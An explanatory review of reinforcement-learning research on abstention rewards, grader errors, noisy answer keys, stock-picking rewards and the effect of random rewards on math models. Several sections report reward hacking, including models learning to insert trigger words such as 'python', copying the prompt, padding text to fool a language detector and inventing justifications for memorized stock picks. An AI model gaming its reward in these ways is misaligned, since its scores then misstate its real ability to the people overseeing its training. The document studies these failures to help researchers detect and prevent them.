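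The closest case to multiple choice is a set of CRAG questions that name the candidates, such as "Which is larger, A or B?" A Llama model trained by imitation always answered and was right 51.5% of the time, about chance level. The model trained with the three-way reward abstained on 14.6% of the questions, but it also answered more of them correctly, with 68.9% right and 16.5% wrong.

Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining while keeping the other two at 1 and −1. An abstention reward of $a$ makes abstaining the better choice when the chance of being right is below $(1+a)/2$:

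| Reward for abstaining | Abstain if chance is below | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The top row is equivalent to deducting a third of a point for a wrong answer, which makes a blind guess among four options worth zero on average. The model abstained more as the threshold rose, roughly as expected from the arithmetic. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) similarly finds that moderate rewards for abstaining reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

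A model can also learn to abstain too often. *KARL* (2026) describes an "abstention collapse" under fixed rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. In its experiments, most of the groups that influenced abstention contained only abstentions and wrong answers. Abstaining always gets the positive advantage in such a group. Once the model abstains in every rollout for a question, that question produces no further updates, even if the model could have learned to answer it.

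*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) presents a theory of this kind of collapse as a caveat to the proposal by Kalai and colleagues. The fix it suggests resembles a method in which the model reports its confidence along with its answer. The reward combines correctness with a penalty for the squared gap between that confidence and the result. Under this reward, a blind guesser among four options averages about +0.06 if it reports 25% confidence and −0.5 if it claims to be certain. The model can therefore keep trying to answer, but it gets a lower reward for bluffing than for admitting doubt.

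Other methods adjust the abstention reward to the difficulty of the question. In *TIAR* (2026), it ranges from 1 when every attempt fails to −1 when every attempt succeeds. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trains models that search for information, bases it on the model's estimated chance of failure before this training. If the difficulty estimates are accurate, both rules still put the break-even point at 50%, before any further adjustments. In *TIAR*, adjusting the reward doubles the difference in reward between answering and abstaining.

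### Looking for more evidence

An agent that can gather information can do so instead of guessing or abstaining. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which an object is hidden under one of four cups. After the agent has lifted two cups without finding the object, it is equally likely to be under either of the other two. A correct guess at this point receives the full outcome reward. Before training, the agents often guessed even after writing that several answers were still possible.

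Sin and colleagues replaced the outcome reward with one based on what the agent could know. The simulator calculates which answers are still consistent with the evidence and scores each action on that basis. Lifting another cup earns close to zero, while guessing a cup earns about −7, whether or not the object is under it.

With this reward, the share of answers that the agents gave too early fell from 76–87% to 44–46%, and accuracy improved for all three models on all three benchmarks. Training on the outcome reward left them less accurate on average than before training. The agents improved by gathering enough evidence more often, since at the same level of evidence they were no more accurate than before training. The method needs a simulator that can list every possible answer and rule out those that conflict with the evidence, which isn't available for an ordinary exam question.

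## Errors by the grader and chance in the world

So far, luck has come from the model guessing an answer that happens to match the answer key. But the grader can also make mistakes, and some questions have answers that depend on chance, such as whether a share price will rise next week. In either case, a bad attempt can earn a reward and a good one can go unrewarded.

The effect on training depends largely on whether the noise hits rollouts separately or together, and on whether the model can bring it about:

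| Kind of noise | Example | Do more rollouts on the same question average it out? | Can the model cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent for each rollout | A grader that misjudges one answer in ten at random | Yes | No |
| Shared by all rollouts on a question | A wrong answer in the key, or a surprise on the stock market | No | No |
| Exploitable | A grader that accepts any answer containing a certain word | No | Yes |

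Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, similarly distinguish random grading errors, which depend only on whether the answer is right, from systematic ones, which depend on the question or on what the model wrote. A systematic error is exploitable if the grader accepts wrong answers and the model can learn to trigger the error.

### One formula for luck and grading errors

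Two rates describe a grader's mistakes. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers it accepts, and the false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of right answers it rejects. Subtracting both from 1 gives

$$J = 1 - \text{FPR} - \text{FNR}$$

Statisticians call this Youden's index. $J$ is 1 for a perfect grader, 0 for one that tosses a coin or accepts everything, and negative for one that accepts wrong answers more often than right ones.

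Rad and colleagues show that, in a large group, the average advantage of right answers exceeds that of wrong ones by $J/s$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. So training should favor right answers if $J$ is positive, drift if it is zero, and favor wrong answers if it is negative.

Wen and colleagues' theorem has the same form, with $\alpha-\beta$ in place of $J$. The two formulas become identical if "correct" means "soundly reasoned". Gupta and Joshi point out that this is a choice, and that a right answer reached through flawed steps then counts as a false positive. The false-positive rate becomes $\beta$, the chance that flawed reasoning earns a reward. The false-negative rate becomes $1-\alpha$, the chance that sound reasoning misses one. Then

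$$J = 1 - \beta - (1-\alpha) = \alpha - \beta$$

When lucky answers and grading errors occur together, their effects multiply. Suppose the grader's mistakes depend only on whether the final answer is right, and $J$ again describes how well it judges answers. A sound rollout earns a reward with probability $\text{FPR} + \alpha J$, and a flawed one with probability $\text{FPR} + \beta J$. The difference is $J(\alpha-\beta)$. In the earlier example with a hundred rollouts, $\alpha-\beta$ was 0.65. A grader that accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones has a $J$ of 0.7, which reduces the difference to 0.455. Training still favors sound reasoning, but less strongly.

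### Random mistakes

To test the prediction about the sign of $J$, Rad and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 10,000 Python problems. They ran each program against its tests and then changed some of the verdicts at random, separately for each rollout. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt. These are the averages of five runs:

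| $J$ | Wrong programs accepted | Right programs rejected | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The sign of $J$ determined the direction of learning, as predicted. Rad and colleagues also predict that random errors only slow learning while $J$ is positive, so a noisy run should eventually catch up with a clean one. Their experiment can't confirm this because it stopped after two passes through the data, with the noisy runs still behind. The prediction also leaves out the usual penalty for drifting away from the original model. With that penalty, accuracy in their equations levels off short of perfect, by an amount that depends on $J$, however long training continues.

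In the two rows with a $J$ of 0.3, accepting wrong programs did more harm than rejecting right ones. The standard deviation of the rewards explains this better than the pace of learning late in training, which Rad and colleagues connect it to. Their formulas for that stage favor the grader with no false negatives, which did worse. At the start of training, about 87% of programs are wrong, so accepting 70% of them makes the rewards vary a lot, and the advantage formula divides by their standard deviation. In a very large group, the average advantage of right programs would exceed that of wrong ones by 0.68 with the grader that accepts too much, and by 1.56 with the one that rejects too much.

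The experiment used groups of eight, where the difference is smaller. The grader that rejects too much gives no reward to any program in about 73% of these groups, so they produce no update. Correct programs still get about 25% more net push from this grader on average.

### Flipping the reward for a whole question

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, added noise by flipping the rewards for all rollouts on some questions, so that right answers to those questions earned 0 and wrong answers earned 1. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with PPO on 57,000 mathematics problems. Without noise, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from about 5% to a peak of 75.85%. With rewards flipped on 40% of questions, it still peaked at 72.02%. At 50%, where $J$ is zero, training failed.

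At a flip rate of 40%, $J$ is 0.2, so the formula predicts much slower learning. The model still learned quickly. Lv and colleagues suggest that many wrong answers contain useful reasoning that is worth rewarding.

One experiment tested this idea with a reward that did not depend on the model's answers. The model earned points for using any of 40 common phrases, such as "First I need to", and lost points for repeating itself. Its accuracy peaked at 70.21%, then declined because it kept reconsidering its work until it reached its length limit.

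Most of the improvement from 5% to 72.02% therefore didn't require any information about which answers were right. Accurate rewards beat the phrase reward by 5.6 points, while rewards flipped on 40% of questions beat it by 1.8. By that measure, the noise removed about two thirds of the benefit of checking answers, although comparing peak scores gives only a rough estimate.

Tolerance also depends on the model. Llama-3.1-8B was much less tolerant, and Gupta and Joshi report that its training collapsed at a flip rate of 30%, where $J$ is still 0.4.

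Lv and colleagues expected that flipping rewards separately for each rollout would do little lasting harm. A study by Plesner and colleagues, as described by Gupta and Joshi, suggests otherwise. Flipping the rewards of up to 15% of whole groups left the best validation reward within 2 points of a clean run's, while flipping just 10% of individual rollouts lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

The way GRPO calculates advantages probably explains this. If all eight answers to a question are right, flipping the whole group's rewards together leaves them equal, so there is no update. Flipping each reward independently with a probability of 10% would change at least one of the eight 57% of the time. If exactly one changes, that answer gets an advantage of −2.65 although it is as good as the others. These errors cancel over many groups, but until then they add noise to questions that would otherwise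 have produced no update.

### Wrong answers in the key

Flipping the reward on a question rewards every wrong answer equally, while a wrong answer key rewards one particular wrong answer each time the question comes up. The harm from a wrong key depends partly on how often the model gives that answer.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied the worst version of this, in which the answer keys are the model's own mistakes. They started with a dataset that other researchers had built from wrong answers by Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Those researchers had reported that training on it lowered accuracy on MATH-500 by less than 5 points.

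Many of the supposedly wrong answers were right, because some questions had several valid answers and the checking software sometimes failed to recognize an equivalent form. Zhu and Kang used GPT-5 Pro, a symbolic checker and their own inspection to find such cases, and removed 16.4% of the data, leaving 12,769 questions with wrong answer keys.

When trained on these keys instead of correct ones, the same model scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500, 10.0 points lower on the AIME and 8.5 points lower on the AMC. It did no better than a model rewarded for putting any answer in a box. It beat the untrained model on a single attempt, but with more attempts its pass@k was up to 6.1 points lower.

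During training, the model earned an average reward 149% higher with the wrong answer keys than with the right ones, because it only had to repeat mistakes it already tended to make. Zhu and Kang call this a confirmation bias loop.

$J$ is negative on such a question. Suppose that out of 100 rollouts, 30 give the right answer and 20 give the wrong answer listed in the key. The grader rejects all 30 right answers and accepts 20 of the 70 wrong ones, so $J$ is about −0.29. The formula predicts that the model will become less likely to answer that question correctly. It doesn't predict what happens on other questions, where learning to present answers properly may still help.

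Zhu and Kang also tried random whole numbers as answer keys. Accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's, which is surprising because hardly any rollout should match such a key. One possible reason is that a rare match is usually the only success in its group of 16 and gets an advantage of +3.87, so the largest updates in that run would come from coincidence.

Ordinary human mistakes can also reduce accuracy. Zhu and Kang took 600 training questions from BIRD, a collection in which models translate questions into database queries, and found errors in 372 of them. The five models they tested scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original questions than when trained on corrected versions. A method that adjusts updates for the grader's error rates didn't reliably help, probably because it assumes that errors are independent of the question. It had also failed in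 the mathematics experiments, even when they supplied the true rates.

### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Egashira and colleagues planted errors in a grader for decimal sums, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Software can calculate the right answer to these, so the researchers could track true accuracy even while the model trained on a faulty reward. They used Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B. These are their accuracies on new sums, from single attempts:

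| Grader during training | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

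Random errors did relatively little harm, while the "python" error destroyed the models' ability to add. The models began writing Python code instead of their usual working, and they invented its output because nothing was running the code. One such rollout gave −33.054 for the sum above, whose answer is 79.637. The word "Certainly" fits at the start of an ordinary solution and leaves the arithmetic intact, but the model still stopped improving because all rewards are equal once every rollout contains the word.

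To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's conditional advantage. They calculate each rollout's advantage with an accurate grader, then average it over the rollouts that contain the trigger. A negative value means that the trigger tends to come with wrong answers. They also tested three-word phrases as triggers for OLMo, including these:

| Phrase | Share of rollouts before training | Conditional advantage | True accuracy reached |
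|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |

Phrases that came with right answers spread along with good arithmetic, until the model could earn the reward with the phrases alone and progress stalled. For example, "Reason step by" appears in the prompt, and the model learned to copy the prompt repeatedly instead of answering. "Let me verify" had a similar conditional advantage, but it was rarer and faded before the model learned to exploit it.

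A model can't exploit a trigger it never produces. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so that error had no effect on it.

### Why a low error rate can mislead

The "python" result seems to conflict with the rule that a positive $J$ leads to learning. Suppose 10% of rollouts contain a trigger and give a wrong answer, while the other 90% attempt the sum and get it right one time in five. In a hundred rollouts, 18 are right and 82 are wrong. The grader accepts all 18 right answers and the 10 wrong ones that contain the trigger. Its false-positive rate is therefore 12% and its $J$ is 0.88, which is better than that of any noisy grader in Rad and colleagues' experiment.

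But the trigger always earns the reward, while an honest attempt earns it only 20% of the time. The mean reward is 0.28 and the standard deviation is about 0.449, so each trigger rollout gets an advantage of +1.60 and honest attempts average −0.18. Training therefore discourages honest arithmetic from the first step. As the trigger spreads, the false-positive rate rises toward 100% and $J$ falls toward zero.

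At the start, right answers have a higher average advantage than wrong ones, as the formula predicts. But using the trigger earns more reward on average than the honest method, as the shortcut did in the earlier example. Random error can't cause this because it doesn't favor any method. The grader that accepted half of all wrong answers at random had a $J$ of only 0.5, but $J$ stayed at that level throughout training.

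The effect also depends on how reliably the grader makes the error. When it accepted "python" answers only half the time, the models learned almost normally and didn't exploit the trigger. At first, the trigger was still rewarded more often than honest arithmetic, which succeeded in about a fifth of attempts. But honest arithmetic can improve to around 90%, and apparently did so before the trigger spread. When the grader accepted the trigger 80% of the time, Qwen's accuracy began to collapse, then partly recovered after about 100 steps.

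Removing some of a grader's errors can make the trained model less accurate. In another experiment, Egashira and colleagues compared a grader that accepted wrong answers within a certain distance on either side of the right one with a grader that accepted them on only one side. The second grader accepted strictly fewer wrong answers, yet both models they tested ended up less accurate with it. The researchers think the one-sided reward pushed the models toward consistently overestimating or underestimating.

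Errors that reject right answers are less dangerous because the model can learn to avoid them. In an extreme case, the grader rejected every answer written in English, which at first meant nearly all of them. The Qwen model switched to Chinese, while the OLMo model kept writing in English but added repetitive words that made the language detector misidentify the language. Both models then learned arithmetic, but later than usual.

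Occasionally using an accurate grader also helps. Doing so at every tenth step mostly prevented the stalls, but preventing the "python" collapse required it at every second step. Even then, the models usually kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct working.

Researchers deliberately introduced all of these errors, but similar failures occur with graders that developers use in practice. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run, judged by a language model, in which 94.26% of outputs became the words "Thought Process:".

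### Tests that let wrong programs pass

Some natural errors do much less damage. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, examined MBPP, a collection of short Python tasks with about three tests each. A wrong program can easily pass so few tests, and it will pass them again whenever the model writes it. An expanded version adds about 105 tests per task.

Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on 250 tasks for 400 steps, basing the reward on either the original tests or the extra ones. Zhang ran each version five times, kept everything else the same, and chose the main comparison and its margin in advance.

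Training reward was 8.37 points higher with the original tests than with the extra tests. On new tasks, though, the two sets of models performed almost identically. Those trained on the extra tests scored 0.20 points higher, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to +0.74.

Part of the explanation is that the extra tests are also sometimes wrong. Zhang judged about 48% of the 2,821 rewarded programs that failed them to be incorrect. The others failed for reasons such as invalid inputs or faulty tests. Even so, the model received rewards for more than 1,300 programs with real bugs. In about 12% of the groups where at least one program passed the original tests, every program that passed them failed the extra ones, so training made only these suspect programs more likely.

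The model didn't seem to learn to exploit the weak tests. The share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests was at its usual level from the first steps and didn't grow, even in a longer run of 800 steps. For most tasks with persistent errors, the untrained models already produced the same wrong outputs. Zhang concludes that the tests selected mistakes the models already made and didn't introduce new ones.

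The difference from "python" is probably how widely a trick works. That word earned a reward on every question, so the model could learn a single habit. A gap in one task's tests lets a particular bug earn a reward there, but that bug does not help on the next task. On the task with the most persistent errors, all 55 genuinely wrong programs were different from one another.

Training on the original tests may have done some harm on tasks with weak tests. On new tasks of this kind, the Qwen models trained that way did 1.6 points worse, but this result depended on a few tasks and didn't replicate clearly in two other model families. All of the models were small, so a more capable one might find tricks that these missed.

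Weak tests are easy to find before training. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. This count predicted fairly accurately which tasks would later reward suspect programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

### Learning from the stock market

When outcomes depend on chance, a grader can record them perfectly and still give misleading rewards. Careful analysis of a company can still lead to a loss, and careless analysis to a profit. If sound analysis picks a winner 55% of the time and unsound analysis 50%, then $\alpha-\beta$ is only 0.05. That difference would reach two standard errors only after about 800 independent outcomes for each kind of analysis.

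In *Trade-R1*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026) used GRPO with eight rollouts to train an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model to choose stocks. For each trading day, the model read a long summary of Chinese financial news and followed one of 15 investing styles, such as looking for reliable dividends. The basic reward was the portfolio's return over the next ten days, after costs, minus the return of the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies.

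They also had a language model score each rollout's consistency from 0 to 1. The score averages three judgments: whether the news supports the reasoning, whether the decision follows from the reasoning, and whether the news supports the decision. Their gated reward combines this score, $s$, with the market reward, $r$:

$$G(r,s) = \begin{cases} r\,(0.5+s) & \text{if } r > 0 \\ r\,(2-s) & \text{if } r \le 0 \end{cases}$$

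A gain of 4 points becomes 6 if the reasoning is fully consistent and 2 if it is not consistent at all. A loss of 4 points stays at −4 with fully consistent reasoning but doubles to −8 with no consistency. Gains and losses need different rules because multiplying every return by the consistency score $s$ would let the model shrink its losses by reasoning badly. When Sun and colleagues tried this, the score averaged 0.711 on profitable decisions but only 0.578 on losing ones.

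They trained on Chinese stocks from July 2024 to June 2025, then tested the models on Chinese and US stocks from July to October 2025. They also tried a simpler reward that adds $2s$ to the return:

| | Return, China | Consistency, China | Return, US | Consistency, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 32.60% | 0.897 | 16.90% | 0.774 |
| Market return only | 37.62% | 0.437 | 12.63% | 0.659 |
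| Return plus $2s$ | 39.38% | 0.956 | 11.40% | 0.758 |
| Gated reward | 37.76% | 0.974 | 15.34% | 0.777 |

Training on market returns alone raised the return in China by 5 points but halved the consistency score. The rate of hallucinated claims rose from 1.9% to 22.5%. Sun and colleagues believe the model memorized which stocks had done well during the training year and made up reasons for choosing them.

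The gated reward kept the higher return in China without that loss of consistency. But training rewarded the consistency score directly, so a high score isn't independent evidence of better reasoning. The researchers also stopped training at a fixed step and say a longer run might teach the model to fool the judge.

On US stocks, every trained model earned less than the untrained one. The gated model came closest, but its returns had a standard deviation of 4.3 points over five runs, so its lead of 2.7 points over the market-only model is weak evidence that it generalizes better. Those five runs also share the same four months of market history, which contain only about eight separate ten-day periods. They show how much the training varies, but not how the models would do in a different market.

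The gate can't identify luck, either, because it checks whether a decision fits the news. A decision backed by a consistent argument can still profit from an event nobody could have foreseen. The gate halves the reward for a profitable decision with no support, and it doesn't reduce the penalty for a well-supported decision that loses money.

### A forecast that usually wins and still loses

Forecasting gives a simpler example of the same problem. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening. One forecast says 0.7, which is exactly right, and another says 0.99. A common way to score them is squared error, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower error is better:

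| | Chance | Error of 0.7 | Error of 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens | 70% | 0.09 | 0.0001 |
| Event doesn't happen | 30% | 0.49 | 0.9801 |
| Average | | 0.21 | 0.294 |

The overconfident forecast wins 70% of the time, but its occasional failures are so large that it loses on average. It takes many events to show this reliably. If each event is independent and has the same 70% chance, the accurate forecaster's chance of having the lower total error is:

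| Number of events | Chance that 0.7 is ahead |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 5 | 83% |
| 10 | 85% |
| 20 | 89% |
| 40 | 98% |

At about 40 events, the average difference between the two forecasts reaches two standard errors.

More rollouts on one event can't replace more events. On an exam question, more rollouts expose a lucky guess, but all rollouts on an event share the same outcome. If the event happens, a forecast of 0.99 scores higher than a forecast of 0.7, however many rollouts there are. A developer who can run 320 rollouts would learn far more from 40 events with eight rollouts each than from one event with 320.

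GRPO adds a further problem because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which removes the size of the errors. Suppose four rollouts in a group give an event a probability of 0.7 and four give it 0.99, and the reward is minus the squared error. If the event happens, the 0.99 forecasts get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1. If it doesn't, the signs reverse but the advantages are no larger, even though the 0.99 forecasts have a much bigger error. When such events happen 70% of the time, the 0.99 forecasts get an average advantage of +0.4, so training on more events makes the model more overconfident.

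Leaving out the division, as Dr. GRPO does, fixes this. The 0.99 forecasts then get +0.045 when the event happens and −0.245 when it doesn't, for an average of −0.042. Trade-R1 keeps the division, so a day when its eight portfolios differ by a fraction of a percent can count as much as a day when one of them loses heavily. That could favor strategies that win slightly on most days and lose badly on a few.

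## Why rewards assigned at random can raise scores

Rad and colleagues' formula predicts that a model will drift without learning anything if a coin toss decides every reward. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, found an exception when they used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model that Alibaba built for mathematics. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points with coin-toss rewards, compared with 29.1 points with accurate ones.

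### Five rewards and ten models

Shao and colleagues also tried rewards between these two extremes. The model started at 49.4%, and these are its gains after 300 training steps:

| Reward | What earns a point | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | The right answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | The untrained model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | A wrong answer that was the untrained model's most common one | 24.1 |
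| Random | A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Format | Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

The incorrect reward's success is easier to explain. Shao and colleagues suggest that many of the wrong answers are close to the right ones, so the reward still favors reasoning that is mostly correct. A rollout must also state a readable answer to match the key, so the reward partly works as a format reward. Zhu and Kang's results support this, since a similar model trained on its own wrong answers did no better than one rewarded for boxing any answer.

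The random reward doesn't depend on what the model writes. The model improved by 15 to 20 points whether each rollout had a 70%, 50%, 30% or 0.1% chance of a reward, although the speed varied. At 0.1%, only about one question in each batch of 64 has a reward for any of its 16 rollouts, and the rewarded rollout usually gets the largest possible advantage. At 0%, all rewards are equal and the model didn't change.

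Shao and colleagues trained ten models, and most of the others didn't benefit. The Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed flat or got worse with random, incorrect and format rewards. OLMo models come from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes their training data. Both improved substantially only with accurate rewards. A smaller Qwen mathematics model also benefited from random rewards, but later and by less.

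The gains also depended on the test. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 15.3 points with accurate rewards and 10.2 with random ones. On AIME 2025, whose questions came out after the model, the rewards other than the accurate one changed its score by −0.4 to +4.5 points. Each test has only 30 questions, so small differences mean little.

### Why a coin toss should teach nothing

If 12 of 16 rollouts are right, a fair coin rewards six of the right ones on average and leaves the other six unrewarded. GRPO then raises the probability of the first six and lowers that of the other six, so the fact that most of the rewarded answers are right doesn't explain why random rewards raise scores.

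The same is true of any rollout, whatever it contains. The advantages in a group sum to zero, and the coin treats all rollouts alike, so each must have the same expected advantage:

$$E[A_i] = \frac{1}{G}\,E\Big[\sum_{j=1}^{G} A_j\Big] = 0$$

The individual updates aren't small, though. With 16 rollouts, each rewarded by a fair coin flip, the average size of an advantage is about 0.97, close to what an accurate grader gives when half the answers are right. So the model gets full-strength updates in directions unrelated to correctness, and the question is why they would add up to an improvement.

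### A good habit and a low starting score

Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 solutions, although it could not run it. Asked for the distance between the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3), it wrote a short program, wrote the output "10.816653826391969" itself, and correctly answered $3\sqrt{13}$. Egashira and colleagues' models lost their ability to add when they took up a similar habit, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B was more accurate when it wrote code. It got 60.9% of those answers right, compared with 28.0% when it used only words.

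Random rewards raised the share of solutions with code to as much as 95.6%. If accuracy with code and accuracy with words had each stayed the same, that shift alone would have brought the score to about 59.5%, a gain of 10 points. This estimate is rough, because code may not suit the questions that the model previously solved in words. Averaged over the different rewards, 58.3% of the improvement came from questions where the model switched from words to code.

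Shao and colleagues then encouraged the habit directly by making Qwen start with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training. The same sentence lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%. When they rewarded only solutions without Python, the format reward stopped helping Qwen but the incorrect reward still helped, so code can't be the whole explanation. Qwen also tended to repeat itself, and a reward for avoiding repetition improved its score too.

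The starting score was also misleadingly low. When Shao and colleagues replaced the usual instructions with Latin placeholder text, the untrained model scored 68.8%, a gain of 19.4 points. That is almost as much as it gained from training with random rewards. They note that other irrelevant prompts didn't always help.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found a related problem with the chat template, the markers that mark where each message begins and ends. (This is not the Wu team that tested whether models refuse to answer.) Before training, the Qwen model did much better without the template. Much of its apparent gain from training came from getting used to the template, which raised its score to the level it could already reach without the template.

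All this shows what there was to gain, but it doesn't explain how coin tosses brought it out. Chance is one possibility. Suppose the share of solutions with code wanders in no particular direction until one method takes over completely. Starting from 65%, code would take over in 65% of runs and words in the other 35%. The result would be:

| Method that takes over | Share of runs | Final accuracy | Change |
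|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 65% | 60.9% | +11.5 |
| Words | 35% | 28.0% | −21.4 |
| Average | | 49.4% | 0 |

A single run of this experiment would probably show a large gain, even though the average gain is zero. But Shao and colleagues repeated their training with different random seeds and saw consistent gains under standard GRPO. Random drift wouldn't produce such consistency, so they looked for something in the algorithm that favors common habits.

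### The clipping explanation

Their candidate was clipping, the limit that GRPO puts on how far an update can move the probability of a token. The training software samples a large batch of rollouts and then makes several updates from it, eight in this experiment. After the first update, the model is no longer quite the one that wrote the rollouts. Let $\rho$ be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it. For each token, GRPO maximizes

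$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

where $A$ is the advantage and the clip function keeps $\rho$ between the two limits. Shao and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 0.2. Once a token has become more than 20% more likely, a positive advantage no longer pushes it up, but a negative one still pushes it down. The reverse happens when it has become more than 20% less likely:

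| Current value of $\rho$ | Positive advantage | Negative advantage | Average with coin-toss rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | Pushes up | No push | Up |
| 0.8 to 1.2 | Pushes up | Pushes down | Zero |
| Above 1.2 | No push | Pushes down | Down |

Clipping therefore pulls tokens back toward their old probabilities on average, but it restrains rare tokens more than common ones. A token with a probability of 0.85 has limits of 0.68 and 1.02. Since no probability exceeds 1, it can rise to certainty without being pulled back. A token with a probability of 0.02 has limits of 0.016 and 0.024, so the pull starts after a rise of only 0.004. Shao and colleagues argue that this asymmetry strengthens whatever the model already does most. That helps Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose usual approach works well, but not OLMo2-7B-SFT, which writes code 98% of the time even though it is right more often when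 it uses words.

The researchers tested the idea by removing clipping. With clipping, the average token probability, the use of code and the score all rose. Without it, the score didn't improve on average, although some runs reached high accuracy by chance. In one version they turned clipping off in the software, which made training erratic. In two others they made only one update per batch, so clipping never applied. But those two versions also made an eighth as many updates, which could by itself explain why the models changed so little.

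*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with the same model, training data and main settings, but got nearly the opposite result. The score sometimes fell with clipping and often rose without it. The repeat used the default prompt of a different software package, which might explain the conflict because this model is very sensitive to prompts.

Chen and colleagues also found that clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens in their runs. Using an average of 0.1%, they proved that the ordinary training signal was at least 17 times larger than the correction from clipping at the upper limit. They conclude that clipping gives the model nothing useful to learn from.

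The calculation isn't decisive, because it compares sizes and ignores direction. With coin-toss rewards, the ordinary signal is noise that largely cancels over many updates, while a small bias in a constant direction accumulates. If the noise in each update is 17 times larger than the bias, the accumulated bias matches the accumulated noise after about $17^2$, or 290, updates. The true ratio may be much larger than 17, so this doesn't show that the clipping explanation is right. The runs without clipping are better evidence against that explanation than the calculation is.

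The two teams agree that clipping makes the model's output less varied. Chen and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible outputs. Entropy fell with clipping and rose without it, but the score could improve in either case. Clipping probably concentrates the model on its existing habits, but that doesn't guarantee a higher score.

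### Memorized test questions

Wu and colleagues suspected that the model had seen the test. They gave it the first 60% of each question and counted how often it reproduced the rest exactly:

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |

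In one case, a related Qwen model received only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". It completed the question, which asks how many such $n$ make $2^{24}$ a perfect $n$th power, and correctly answered 7. Llama continued with a different question. Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 questions correctly, compared with Llama's 2.4%.

This is strong evidence of contamination, meaning that the model's training data before RLVR included test questions. To see whether contamination explains the gains, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems with five or ten steps, such as expressions with fractions and squares. They trained on 700 problems of each length and tested on another 300. Accurate rewards steadily improved Qwen's results, eventually beyond the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains on the five-step problems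 and almost none on the ten-step ones. When they inverted the rewards, performance collapsed.

Wu and colleagues see clipping as part of the memorization explanation, because a memorized answer consists of tokens that already have high probabilities. But their experiment changed more than contamination. The answers were long decimals, and the accurate reward gave partial credit for close answers because exact matches were almost impossible. Writing code without running it may help much less with these calculations than with competition problems. Random rewards could therefore fail here even if they had raised MATH-500 scores by making a useful habit more common.

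The model also seems to have learned more than individual answers. Shao and colleagues report that it stays accurate when the numbers in familiar benchmark questions change, which it couldn't do by recalling stored answers. When they retold the same problems as different stories, it stopped writing code. Perhaps it had learned methods for familiar types of question, along with some of the questions themselves.

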